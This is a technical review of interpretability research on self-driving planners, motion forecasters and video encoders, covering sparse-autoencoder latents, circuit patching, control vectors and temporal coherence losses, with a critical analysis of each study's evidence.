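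GTRS has separate scoring heads, so an intervention can show which part of the driving score a latent affects. Testing every latent on every head takes a lot of computation, so Motzkus and Bernhard narrowed the search in three steps to find a circuit, a small set of latents that accounts for much of a head's output.

The first step, *attribution patching*, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all latents at once:

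$$a_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

Here $f_h$ is the output of head $h$, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ in the current scene, and $\bar{z}_i$ is its average over the dataset. If the gradient is 0.5, the latent's value is 0.8 and its average is 0.2, the estimated contribution is $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.3$. Motzkus and Bernhard average the absolute values of these contributions over the dataset and give the result the sign of the contributions' mean.

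The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is inaccurate when a head's score is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head turns a number $u$ into a score between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-u})$. If $u = 5$, of which a latent contributes 4, the score is 0.993. The gradient predicts that removing the latent would lower the score by 0.027, but the score would fall to 0.731, a drop about ten times as large. The traffic-light head may often give scores this extreme, because most paths in most scenes break no traffic-light rule.

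*Activation patching* changes the latents and measures the effect instead of estimating it. Motzkus and Bernhard take the strongest candidates from the first step, twice as many as they want in the circuit. They set each latent to its average value, recompute the heads, and record the mean absolute change in each score. This corrects errors in the estimates for the candidates, but a latent that the gradient ranked too low is never tested.

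The last step, *pruning*, drops latents whose effect is below a fixed fraction of the largest effect on that head. Because the threshold is relative, every head keeps at least one latent, even if all the effects are tiny. If the largest effect on a head were 0.001 and the fraction 10%, a latent that changed the score by 0.0002 would stay in the circuit. A circuit diagram therefore needs to show the effect size of each link.

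One link connects latent 58, a "car ahead" latent, to the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this link to a learned correlation between leading cars and traffic lights. A car close in front is useful evidence that a light may be near, but whether a path obeys the light depends on the light itself. Relying on the car ahead fails when the ego vehicle is first in the queue or follows a van that runs a red light.

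Patching latent 58 can show that the head uses this information, but not that it should. A feature can be causal inside the planner, so that changing it changes the score, even if what it represents doesn't determine compliance on the road. This is one reason a successful intervention doesn't show that a planner is trustworthy.

Latent 58 might also respond partly to traffic lights, so patching it could remove information about both the car and the light. Editing the camera images to remove the leading car but keep the red light would help test this. If latent 58 stayed active, "car ahead" would be an incomplete label. If the latent's activation and the traffic-light score both changed, the traffic-light head would depend on the car.

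### Zeroing three latents in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard also used their circuits to change how GTRS drives. They chose latent 177 because it negatively influenced several heads, and added latents 59 and 71, which correlate closely with it and also affect several heads. They set all three to zero throughout the evaluation. The benchmark, rather than the planner's own heads, scored the selected paths.

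| Measure | Unchanged SAE | Three latents at zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |

The change has a large effect on the paths. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, it replaces risky, fast paths with more moderate ones that keep to the lane. But GTRS scores 0.524 without an SAE, so the improvement over the original planner is 0.069. The rest of the 0.096 gain only makes up for damage the SAE had done.

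The gain comes mainly from the multipliers in the EPDMS, especially the one for staying on drivable ground. Among the weighted terms, the drop in progress subtracts $0.100 \times 5/16 \approx 0.031$, and the better time to collision adds back about 0.021. Traffic-light compliance, which Motzkus and Bernhard also list as an improvement, was already almost perfect and rose by only 0.0002.

Progress fell by 0.10, so the planner may simply have become more cautious. A shorter path has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, whatever the removed latents represented. GTRS might get a similar result without an SAE by giving less weight to its progress estimate when it selects a path. If that also raised the EPDMS to about 0.59, removing the three latents would just be an indirect way to slow the car down.

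Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that latent 177 represents harmful behaviour, but they don't say what it or the other two respond to. A useful latent can also have a negative influence on several heads. For example, one that detects an oncoming lorry should lower the scores for collisions, time to collision and driving direction when a path crosses into the lorry's lane. Removing such a latent could be dangerous even if the average score went up.

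They also don't say which scenes they used to choose the latents. If they used the evaluation scenes, the choice may reflect quirks of those scenes, and the gain could shrink on new drives. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three latents out of 256, so even a small search could find a set that raises the score by chance. Choosing latents by their influence on the heads is safer than trying sets until the EPDMS rises, provided they tried only this set.

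Removing random latents for comparison would show how unusual the result is. Motzkus and Bernhard report no such test, but their comparison of SAEs gives a rough idea. With no latents removed, the five TopK dictionaries produce EPDMS values from 0.418 to 0.552, a range of 0.134, so reconstruction errors alone can shift the score by more than 0.096. The dictionary that reaches 0.552 improves on the original planner by 0.028, about 40% of the gain from zeroing the three latents.

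However, 0.593 is higher than the score of any intact SAE in the comparison. Removing the three latents probably did something that ordinary reconstruction error doesn't, but it isn't clear that it corrected a specific mistake. A better test would be to choose the latents on one set of driving logs, measure the effect of removing them on another, and compare it with the effect of removing many random sets of three latents with similar activity.

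### A scoring adapter for SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues tried to improve their planner without changing individual latents. SMTS often has a good path among its 50 proposals but fails to select it. The proposal it selects has an average rank of 16.7 by true distance from the recorded path, where 1 is the closest.

They trained a small network, called an adapter, to predict the error in each proposal's score from the proposal, its original score, and the scene's SAE latents. SMTS adds the predicted correction to the score and selects again, with the proposals and the rest of the planner unchanged. The average rank improved to 15.6, and the average displacement error of the selected paths fell by 3.44%, or about 5 cm if the baseline is the 1.40 m they report for SMTS.

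Two control experiments show how much of this depends on the SAE:

| Scene information given to the adapter | Reduction in displacement error |
|---|---|
| Latents from the trained SAE | 3.44% |
| The original 384-entry activation | 2.74% |
| Output of an encoder that starts random and trains with the adapter | 2.86% |

The raw activation gives 80% of the improvement. The original scorer already receives this activation, so most of the benefit seems to come from training a second network to correct the original scorer. The trained SAE improves on the raw activation by 0.70 percentage points and on the trainable encoder by 0.58, or roughly a centimetre in each case. Gagvani and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

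An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so it can't add information. It may still make the information easier to use, which is how Gagvani and colleagues explain the advantage. The raw activation may also do worse because the SAE normalises its input and the raw control appears to skip that step. The trainable encoder is the closer comparison because it has the same architecture as the SAE.

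The adapter shows that the latents retain information about the scorer's mistakes. It isn't evidence that any particular latent is labeled correctly, because it would work equally well if nobody could interpret the latents.

### CW-Net and the cyclist

Researchers can also choose the names first and make the planner use them. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they built at MIT and the self-driving company Motional. Their planner received a list of detected objects instead of camera images and, like GTRS, computed a vector for each candidate path. Its last layer turned each vector into a reward, and the planner chose the path with the highest reward.

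Kenny and colleagues replaced that layer with two new ones. The first learns from labelled scenes to score each path for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second computes the reward from these scores alone and learns to prefer the paths that the original planner selected. The rest of the network stays unchanged. Everything that affects CW-Net's choice between paths therefore has to pass through the named scores, whereas an SAE latent may be irrelevant to the plan.

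This guarantees that the classifier's scores have a causal route to the plan, but not that their names are accurate. On held-out scenes, precision averaged 23% and recall 77%, so the classifier found most examples of a situation, but most of its detections were false alarms. Even so, CW-Net's driving scores in simulation were within 1% of the original planner's. The classifier's scores can take any value, so they may carry information beyond the situations they are named after, which would explain how CW-Net drove so well with such unreliable labels.

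The names were still useful in a real car. On a closed course, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. But just before each stop, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of scores, which ruled out the cone as the cause. Setting the "approaching stopped vehicle" score to zero and rerunning the planner would test whether that score caused the stops, since other scores also contribute to the reward.

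In another test, the car approached a cyclist and stopped safely every time, but the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the self-driving system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based safety systems had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

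The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* attributes the cyclist stop to an emergency braking procedure that took over when the car got too close. Tomov (2026) adds in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the tests used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner with known gaps.

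The planned paths showed that the planner wasn't responding to the cyclist. The low score alone didn't prove this, because a classifier can miss a cyclist that still affects the rest of the network. A researcher who looked only at the car's movements would have seen repeated, well-timed braking for a cyclist and might have searched the planner for a feature that caused it. To find out whether a latent contributes to braking, researchers need to record the planner's output before any backup system can change it.

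The driver could notice the gap because CW-Net scores a fixed list of named situations, and a score he expected to rise had stayed low. An SAE has no predefined latent for cyclists, so nobody would notice that one was missing unless they looked for it. But an SAE might have a latent for a hazard that nobody thought to put on CW-Net's list.

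## Speed and direction in models that forecast traffic

Kenny and colleagues needed scenes already labelled with concepts such as "close to cyclist" to train CW-Net. For a motion forecaster, a short program can compute many such labels from the tracks, which record each road user's position ten times a second. The program can calculate speed, acceleration and turning from these positions for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, whereas SMTS and GTRS receive these values only for the ego vehicle.

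In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner used these labels to look for speed, acceleration and turning directions in three forecasters: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. Each forecaster represents a road user's recent motion with activations of 128 numbers and predicts six possible paths. The training data came from two collections of recorded traffic, Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2. The input was 1.1 seconds of past motion for Waymo Open Motion and 5 seconds for Argoverse 2.

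### Sorting motion into classes

Taş and Wagner gave the classes plain names and separated them with fixed thresholds:

| Property | Classes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Backwards, low, moderate, high | Below 0, up to 25, 25 to 50, above 50 km/h |
| Direction | Left, straight, right, stationary | Total change of heading; less than 15° counts as straight |
| Acceleration | Decelerating, constant, accelerating | Distance travelled divided by distance at the initial speed: below 0.9, 0.9 to 1.1, above 1.1 |

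If a car brakes at a constant rate $a$ from an initial speed $v_0$, the ratio in the last row after $T$ seconds is

$$1 - \frac{aT}{2v_0}$$

If a car brakes at 2 m/s² from 36 km/h, its average speed over 1.1 seconds is 0.89 times its initial speed, and it counts as decelerating. From 72 km/h, the same braking gives a ratio of 0.945, which counts as constant speed. Over 5 seconds, the ratio from 72 km/h would be 0.75, which counts as decelerating. If the labels cover the model's input window, which is 1.1 seconds for Waymo and 5 seconds for Argoverse, this may partly explain why 65% of the Waymo examples but only 17% of the Argoverse examples count as constant speed. Taş and Wagner attribute such differences to the kinds of traffic in the two datasets.

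Errors in the tracks carry over into the labels. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, removed physically infeasible trajectories from the Waymo data, which they attributed to noise in data collection. In Argoverse 2, 24% of the examples are labelled as moving backwards and 51% as stationary. A quarter of all road users are very unlikely to have been reversing, so many of the examples labelled as moving backwards may be parked cars whose estimated positions drift slightly.

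The forecasters also receive past speed and acceleration as inputs, so it isn't surprising that their activations contain this information. In RedMotion, the activations that Taş and Wagner changed come from an encoder that processes only the road user's own past motion, without the map, the traffic lights or other vehicles. So a direction in these activations can represent that the road user is slowing, but not that the surroundings require it to slow.

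### Measuring how well the classes separate

Taş and Wagner trained linear probes alongside each forecaster, without letting the probes influence it. The probe on RedMotion identified the speed class correctly in 94.5% of Waymo examples, where always answering "low" would be right 62% of the time. On Argoverse 2, with the same input length, its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with about 53% for always answering "low".

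They treat high accuracy as a sign of neural collapse, in which a network's activations for each class shrink towards the class mean. A more direct measure compares the variance within two classes, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, with the distance between their means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$\text{CDNV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2}$$

"Neural collapse" seems a strong term for RedMotion's results. The score compares the variance within classes to the squared distance between their means, and complete collapse would give 0. RedMotion scores 0.95 on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse 2, so even on Waymo the variance is about as large as the squared distance. A probe can still separate the classes easily, because the variance is spread over 128 dimensions and only the part along the line between the means causes confusion.

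### Fitting a control vector

A control vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation to change the model's output. To fit one for speed, Taş and Wagner paired examples of low and high speed, took the activation at the last past time step of each, and subtracted one from the other. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Wagner (2026), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, writes the two steps as

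$$v = \underset{\lVert u\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; u^\top \text{cov}(D)\,u, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \tau v$$

The rows of $D$ are the differences, $h$ is an activation, and $\tau$ sets the strength and sign of the change. A covariance subtracts out the average difference, so $v$ isn't simply the direction from the average slow activation to the average fast one. The method fits $v$ at the last time step but adds it at every time step.

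Taş and Wagner use the SAE to refine this method. They encode both groups of activations, compute the differences between the latents instead of between the activations themselves, find the main direction among those differences, and decode it into a vector of 128 numbers. They can then discard the SAE, since the forecaster uses only this vector.

In SMTS and GTRS, researchers trained a dictionary first and then tried to interpret its latents. Taş and Wagner start with a label and use the SAE to refine a direction they have already chosen. They don't need to find a single latent for speed, because the direction can combine many latents. The results therefore don't show whether researchers would have found speed with the same SAE if they had no labels.

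### A small improvement in linearity

For the linearity tests, Taş and Wagner scaled the speed vector in RedMotion and measured changes in forecast speed of up to 50% in either direction. They trained SAEs with 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 latents, using an L1 penalty. They also tried a Koopman autoencoder, which learns a code that changes linearly from one time step to the next. The straightness index in the table is the distance between the ends of the calibration curve divided by the curve's length.

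| Method | Pearson | R² | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| SAE, 16 latents | 0.982 | 0.770 | 0.958 |
| SAE, 32 latents | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.985 |
| SAE, 64 latents | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| SAE, 128 latents | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SAE, 256 latents | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.985 |
| SAE, 512 latents | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.984 |
| Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

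The best SAE has as many latents as the activation has entries, so the refinement doesn't depend on an overcomplete dictionary. This SAE is only slightly better than using no autoencoder, and the R² column greatly understates how well the Koopman autoencoder does. With the best-fitting straight line, R² would equal the squared Pearson correlation, which is 0.98 for the Koopman autoencoder, 0.99 for the best SAE and 0.98 without an autoencoder. Taş and Wagner explain the low R² by the range of $\tau$, which is about 100 times smaller for the Koopman vector than for the SAE vector. Their R² therefore partly measures whether one unit of $\tau$ changes the speed by about 1%, which is convenient but could be achieved by rescaling the vector.

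The perfect straightness score may have the same cause. The Koopman curve covers about 1 unit of $\tau$ and 100 percentage points of speed. If the score was computed on these raw axes, any steadily rising curve over the same ranges would score at least 0.99, however it bends.

### Speed, acceleration or "not a pedestrian"

The refined vectors for speed and acceleration are only 9.5° apart, and the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector is 7.8° from the speed vector. Two random directions in 128 dimensions would usually be close to 90° apart. Taş and Wagner expected the similarity because all three changes are associated with faster motion. Adding the "speed" vector therefore also makes the activation look more like a vehicle's, and we can't determine from the forecast which of the three names is right.

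The choice of examples may have caused some of this overlap. Nearly all pedestrians move below 25 km/h and none above 50, so pairs of low and high speed also differ in the type of road user. The Pearson correlation fell to 0.355 when Taş and Wagner compared speeds of 25 to 50 km/h with speeds above 50, which largely removes pedestrians. It was 0.994 when they compared speeds below 25 km/h with speeds of 25 to 50, which keeps the pedestrians. The vector may depend on the difference between pedestrians and vehicles, or between standing and moving. Fitting it on vehicles alone would help separate these two explanations.

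The vector for turning from left to right isn't independent of the speed vector either. Without an SAE, the angle between the two vectors is 122.6°, so a push of 100 to the right includes a push of about $100 \times \cos 122.6° \approx -54$ along the speed vector. In one Argoverse example, pushing a left-turning car to the right by 100 made it stationary. Taş and Wagner suggest that the push cancelled the left turn in the model's representation of the past. If the angle is similar in the model used in that example, the accompanying push toward lower speed could explain at least part of the stop.

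### Halving the forecast speed

Suppose a car has been driving at 10 m/s and RedMotion forecasts that it will continue at that speed, covering 80 metres in 8 seconds. Setting $\tau = -50$ with the SAE vector lowers the forecast speed by roughly 50%, so the path should end after about 40 metres.

Taş and Wagner tested this on Waymo recordings altered to imitate slower drivers. They stretched the first half of each future path over the full time and left the past motion unchanged. In the table, the average error is the displacement error of the closest of the six predicted paths, and the final error is the distance from the actual end point to the nearest predicted one. A miss means none of the six paths came close enough.

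| $\tau$ | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.27 m | 4.62 m | 58.0% |
| −30 | 1.69 m | 2.87 m | 22.4% |
| −50 | 1.17 m | 1.80 m | 23.6% |
| −70 | 1.81 m | 2.04 m | 30.2% |

The average error is lowest at −50, where it falls by 64%, as expected if the calibration holds in these scenes. This is good evidence that the vector changes speed by roughly the intended amount. It is weaker evidence for control vectors as a way to adapt a forecaster, because Taş and Wagner don't compare their method with taking the first half of each forecast and stretching it, which is exactly how they altered the recordings.

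### Impossible paths and other failures

The positions a forecaster outputs after an intervention may not be physically possible. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 10 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². If an intervention raises its speed by 50% but keeps the same bend, the acceleration becomes 11.25 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. In one of Taş and Wagner's examples, raising the speed of a car before a right turn also changed its route to fit the lanes, which is more sensible than keeping the same path.

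Wagner tested for unrealistic paths by varying $\tau$ from −200 to 200 and measuring jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and tortuosity (how winding a path is). Both roughly matched the recordings once $\tau$ rose to about 60, then levelled off. At −200, pedestrian paths had a tortuosity above 2, which Wagner calls unrealistic because even a U-turn has a tortuosity of only about 1.6.

Recorded pedestrians in the Waymo data already have an average tortuosity of 1.87. Someone who stands almost still can have a high tortuosity because small wobbles add length without adding distance. The high values at −200 may therefore partly reflect pedestrians who have nearly stopped. Jerk and tortuosity can also miss impossible motion, such as a pedestrian running in a straight line at a steady 15 m/s. Wagner shows an unrealistic pedestrian forecast at $\tau = 100$ and recommends checking both measures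 whenever someone changes the activations. Limits on speed and sideways acceleration for each type of road user would be a useful addition.

The speed vector was too weak in the Argoverse model with 1.1 seconds of input, where it couldn't lower the forecast speed by more than 3%. Taş and Wagner link this to the model's poorer separation of speed classes. That is plausible, but they compare only two datasets.

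### Unlabelled latents in Wayformer

In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (2025), Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues trained an SAE on a smaller version of Wayformer without choosing in advance which property to look for. The SAE decomposed the scene embedding, which combines the target's past motion with the surrounding road users, the map and the traffic lights. A latent could therefore represent slowing that the scene calls for, which was not possible with the activations in RedMotion's motion encoder.

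The SAE has 49,152 latents, four times the size of the flattened embedding. At most 128 latents are active at once, and about 45% of all latents never became active. When Wayformer used the rebuilt embedding, the closest of its new paths was on average 26 cm from the original model's top-ranked path, compared with the original model's average error of 135 cm. This distance doesn't show whether Wayformer still ranked the same path first.

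Motzkus and colleagues viewed the scenes that activate a latent most and named it by hand:

| Latent | Scenes that activate it most |
|---|---|
| 6958 | Left turns |
| 7828 | Slight right turns that follow the lane |
| 21952 | Dense traffic, with pedestrians on the pavement |
| 23899 | A single scenario |

They name no latent for speed or braking. When they raised latent 6958 in random scenes, the forecasts shifted towards left turns, whatever the scenario. This supports the latent's name and causal role, but it is also a concern, because on a road with no left turn such a forecast would leave the road.

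They also found that changing latent 6958 moved the forecast much further than changing the other latents they tested. This comparison measures distance, not direction, so a latent that made the car stop could also score highly. Motzkus and colleagues consider thorough benchmarking impossible for now because there are no ground-truth explanations or detailed concept labels. But the 15° rule from *Words in Motion* would provide labels for turns. One could count how many forecasts turn left before and after the intervention, and how often the latent is active when the recorded car turns left.

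The paper's main concern is that a spurious or deliberately manipulated input could activate a latent such as 6958 and turn the forecast left. The experiment raised the latent directly, so it doesn't show whether a realistic change to the tracks or map could do the same. The paper also warns that some latents have no clear meaning, and that latent 23899 may be a sign of overfitting.

### Predicting the car alongside

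A latent for dense traffic is useful only if the forecaster responds sensibly to other road users. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted random dummy road users, which received almost the same attribution scores as real neighbours. In another experiment, forecasts were highly sensitive to removing road users whom annotators had judged irrelevant. Latent 21952 could therefore detect dense traffic correctly and still affect the forecast in ways that don't reflect which road users matter.

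Jeon and colleagues tested whether driving models represent where nearby vehicles will go. They divided the surroundings into 64 squares and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Because a vehicle's present position and speed are already good clues to where it will be, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw inputs. The activations gave better predictions than the raw inputs, including in SMART, which forecasts the motion of several road users at once. In a simple imitation-learning model, the gain was much smaller for turning and reversing vehicles than for those driving straight.

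They then changed SMART's representation of a neighbouring vehicle by adding the probe's direction for a different future position. In 51 cases they made the neighbour appear to enter the car's path, and in the other 13 they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's own plan changed in 40 of the 64 cases. But they read that plan with another probe rather than from SMART's forecast, so the path SMART would output might have changed less often.

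## Video encoders and actions that unfold over time

The forecasters that Taş and Wagner studied receive each road user's past speed as an input. A video encoder receives only pixels, so it has to infer motion from how the picture changes. Suppose a car is at 0, 4 and 6 metres in three successive frames. One frame gives its position and two give its speed. Showing that the car is slowing takes all three, because it covered 4 metres in the first interval and only 2 in the second. Brake lights or a car close ahead in a single frame are good clues to slowing, but a car standing at a red light also has its brake lights on, and a driver can slow down by lifting off the accelerator.

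A standard SAE encodes one activation at a time, so a latent can represent slowing only if that activation contains information about several frames.

### A patch, a frame or a whole clip

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on two encoders that handle time differently. DINOv2, an image model, processes the 16 frames of a clip separately and returns 256 patch vectors for each frame. VideoMAE was trained on video to fill in hidden parts of clips. It returns 8 sets of 196 patch vectors per clip, and each vector can depend on the whole clip. Vectors from both models have 768 entries.

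| Vector | What it could represent about braking | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, image model | Brake lights, part of a car ahead | Any change over time |
| One frame, image model | A queue, a junction, a red light | Any change over time |
| One patch, video model | A gap that is closing | Possibly the rest of the scene |
| A whole clip, video model | Slowing from start to finish | Where it happens, and often when |

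A DINOv2 vector can't represent motion, apart from hints such as blur, and an SAE can't add the missing information. Dokme and Vishwanath show a DINOv2 latent that is active in clips of someone pushing an object off a table, mainly on the patches that contain the hand. It must be responding to what a pushing hand looks like in a still picture. A VideoMAE latent with the same top clips could be responding to the hand's shape or to its movement.

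Averaging a clip's DINOv2 vectors over its frames discards their order, so the average is the same if the clip is played backwards. Dokme and Vishwanath give their retrieval model 6,144 numbers per clip, one for each latent, so they evidently pooled the latents over frames and patches. If they pooled by taking the average or the largest value, their DINOv2 results measure only appearance.

### Why latents flicker

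Most of the experiments use Something-Something v2, a collection of 220,000 clips of people handling objects. It has 174 action labels, such as "pushing something from left to right". Dokme and Vishwanath trained each SAE on 10,000 clips, with 6,144 latents and $k = 64$. The standard SAE treats every patch in every frame as a separate example.

TopK can then switch a latent on and off even when the scene hardly changes. In an invented example with $k = 1$, "slowing" scores 0.62, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.60 in four successive frames, while "turning left" stays at 0.61. The score for "slowing" varies by only about 3%, but its value after TopK is 0.62, 0, 0.62 and 0.

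Lag-1 autocorrelation measures this flicker by comparing each value with the next one. Its usual form is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(z_t-\bar z)(z_{t+1}-\bar z)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_t-\bar z)^2}$$

where $z_t$ is the latent's value in frame $t$ and $\bar z$ is its mean. The flickering latent scores −0.75. The original DINOv2 entries average 0.435 and the SAE's latents 0.277, a drop of 36%, and 95% of the latents are below 0.3.

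The measure gives higher values to latents for lasting states than to latents for sudden events, so a low value isn't always a fault. In a clip of 16 frames, a latent that switches on halfway through and stays on scores about 0.81. A latent that marks only the frame in which braking begins scores about −0.07, even if it does so perfectly.

Dokme and Vishwanath also tried smoothing the latents after training. They say this improves coherence but badly damages action classification, which falls from 19.1% to between 7.1% and 8.2%. Their table supports the claim about classification but not the one about coherence. The best smoothed version has an autocorrelation of 0.280, barely above the original 0.277, and the other two are lower, at 0.210 and 0.150. Smoothing a signal normally raises its autocorrelation and hardly changes its average over a clip, so something else may differ between these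 runs.

### Rewarding latents that stay active

Their main remedy changes the training instead. An extra loss rewards the SAE for giving a patch a similar code to the patch at the same position in the next frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j^{+})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the code for patch $i$, $z_i^{+}$ is the code for the same position one frame later, and sim is cosine similarity. The sum over $j$ includes the matching patch and other patches in the batch, which prevents the SAE from giving every patch the same code. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and there is one other patch. If the similarities are 0.8 for the match and 0.6 for the other patch, the loss is 0.13. If flicker lowers the match's similarity to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.69.

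A second version adds the same kind of loss for horizontally neighbouring patches within a frame. The SAE then minimises its ordinary loss plus these two extra losses, each multiplied by a weight that sets its strength. A "raster" version lines up all patches row by row and frame by frame, and compares each with the next in line, so it mostly compares neighbours in the same frame. Dokme and Vishwanath also combined these losses with a Matryoshka design, in which the first 1,228 latents have to rebuild the activation $x$ on their own:

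$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mat}} = 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{high}}\rVert_2^2$$

$\hat{x}_{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from those latents alone. The table shows results for DINOv2. Action accuracy is the share of clips for which a linear probe picks the correct label from the 174 options.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original activations) | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
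| Standard | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal and spatial | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal, Matryoshka | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Temporal, Matryoshka, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Each gain in coherence comes with worse reconstruction. Only the last dictionary is more coherent than DINOv2, and it explains just 28% of the variance. Even the standard SAE leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, whereas the dictionary that Motzkus and Bernhard selected for GTRS explains 99.5%. An action could easily be part of what these dictionaries leave out.

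The temporal loss also assumes that the same position shows the same thing in the next frame. That is reasonable for Something-Something v2, where the camera rarely moves. On Kinetics-400, which has more camera motion, accuracy is 28.3% with the standard SAE and 30.5% with the temporal one, both below the 33.3% from the original DINOv2 activations.

A driving camera moves almost all the time. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, and the car drives at 10 m/s. A parked car 8 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side shifts about 19 pixels in the picture in a quarter of a second, which is more than the width of a DINOv2 patch (14 pixels). While the car waits at a red light, most of the picture doesn't move at all. The temporal loss would therefore pair patches correctly when the car is stationary but often wrongly when it is moving fast, so the quality of the training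 signal would depend on speed. Optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel has moved between frames, could help pair patches correctly. Dokme and Vishwanath mention this option but prefer not to depend on an external tool.

### Classification, retrieval and ablation

The temporal and spatial version with a weight of 0.5 reaches the highest action accuracy, 21.3%, which is 3.9 percentage points above the original activations. The standard SAE already provides 1.7 of those points. The 21.3% is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 29 configurations, although results vary by at most 0.3 points between random seeds.

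Higher probe accuracy doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right directions. In a control experiment, Dokme and Vishwanath froze the decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder. The probe was almost as accurate as with a fully trained SAE (19.6% compared with 19.7%), even though explained variance, measured here on pooled clips, fell from 0.910 to 0.578.

In the retrieval test, a linear model maps each clip to its action label's embedding from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The score is how often the first result is correct.

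| Description of the clip | DINOv2 | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations (768 numbers) | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Activations rebuilt by the SAE (768 numbers) | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Latents, standard SAE (6,144 numbers) | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Latents, best contrastive SAE (6,144 numbers) | 13.1% | 25.1% |

The 2.8-fold improvement for DINOv2 therefore does not depend on temporal training. Dokme and Vishwanath correctly argue that the rebuilt activations show a benefit beyond the larger number of inputs, but it accounts for only 0.8 of the 8.4 points. The rest could come from sparsity or from giving a linear model eight times as many numbers. Testing retrieval with a random expansion to 6,144 numbers would help separate these explanations.

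Dokme and Vishwanath also tested which latents the action probe relies on by setting those with the largest weights to zero, without retraining the probe. In the temporal SAE, removing the top ten lowers accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random latents has no effect. Removing the top 100 lowers accuracy only to 16.1%, a smaller drop than from removing ten. They explain such reversals by interactions between positive and negative weights. The drop from removing ten therefore doesn't show that those latents carry half of the action information, since much of it may come from upsetting the balance between these weights. For each type of SAE, they also chose the version in which ablation had the strongest effect.

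This experiment changes the input to a classifier that the researchers trained themselves. Unlike the interventions on SMTS and GTRS, it doesn't rerun any part of the original model, so it can't show that the encoder uses these latents.

### Monosemanticity depends on who measures similarity

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed a score for this that needs no labels. It asks whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another:

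$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latent's value for image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. Suppose a latent has the values 1, 1 and 0.1 for three images. If the first two images have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 0.2, the score is $(0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.2 \approx 0.78$. When Pach and colleagues asked people which of two latents was more focused, the answers agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases.

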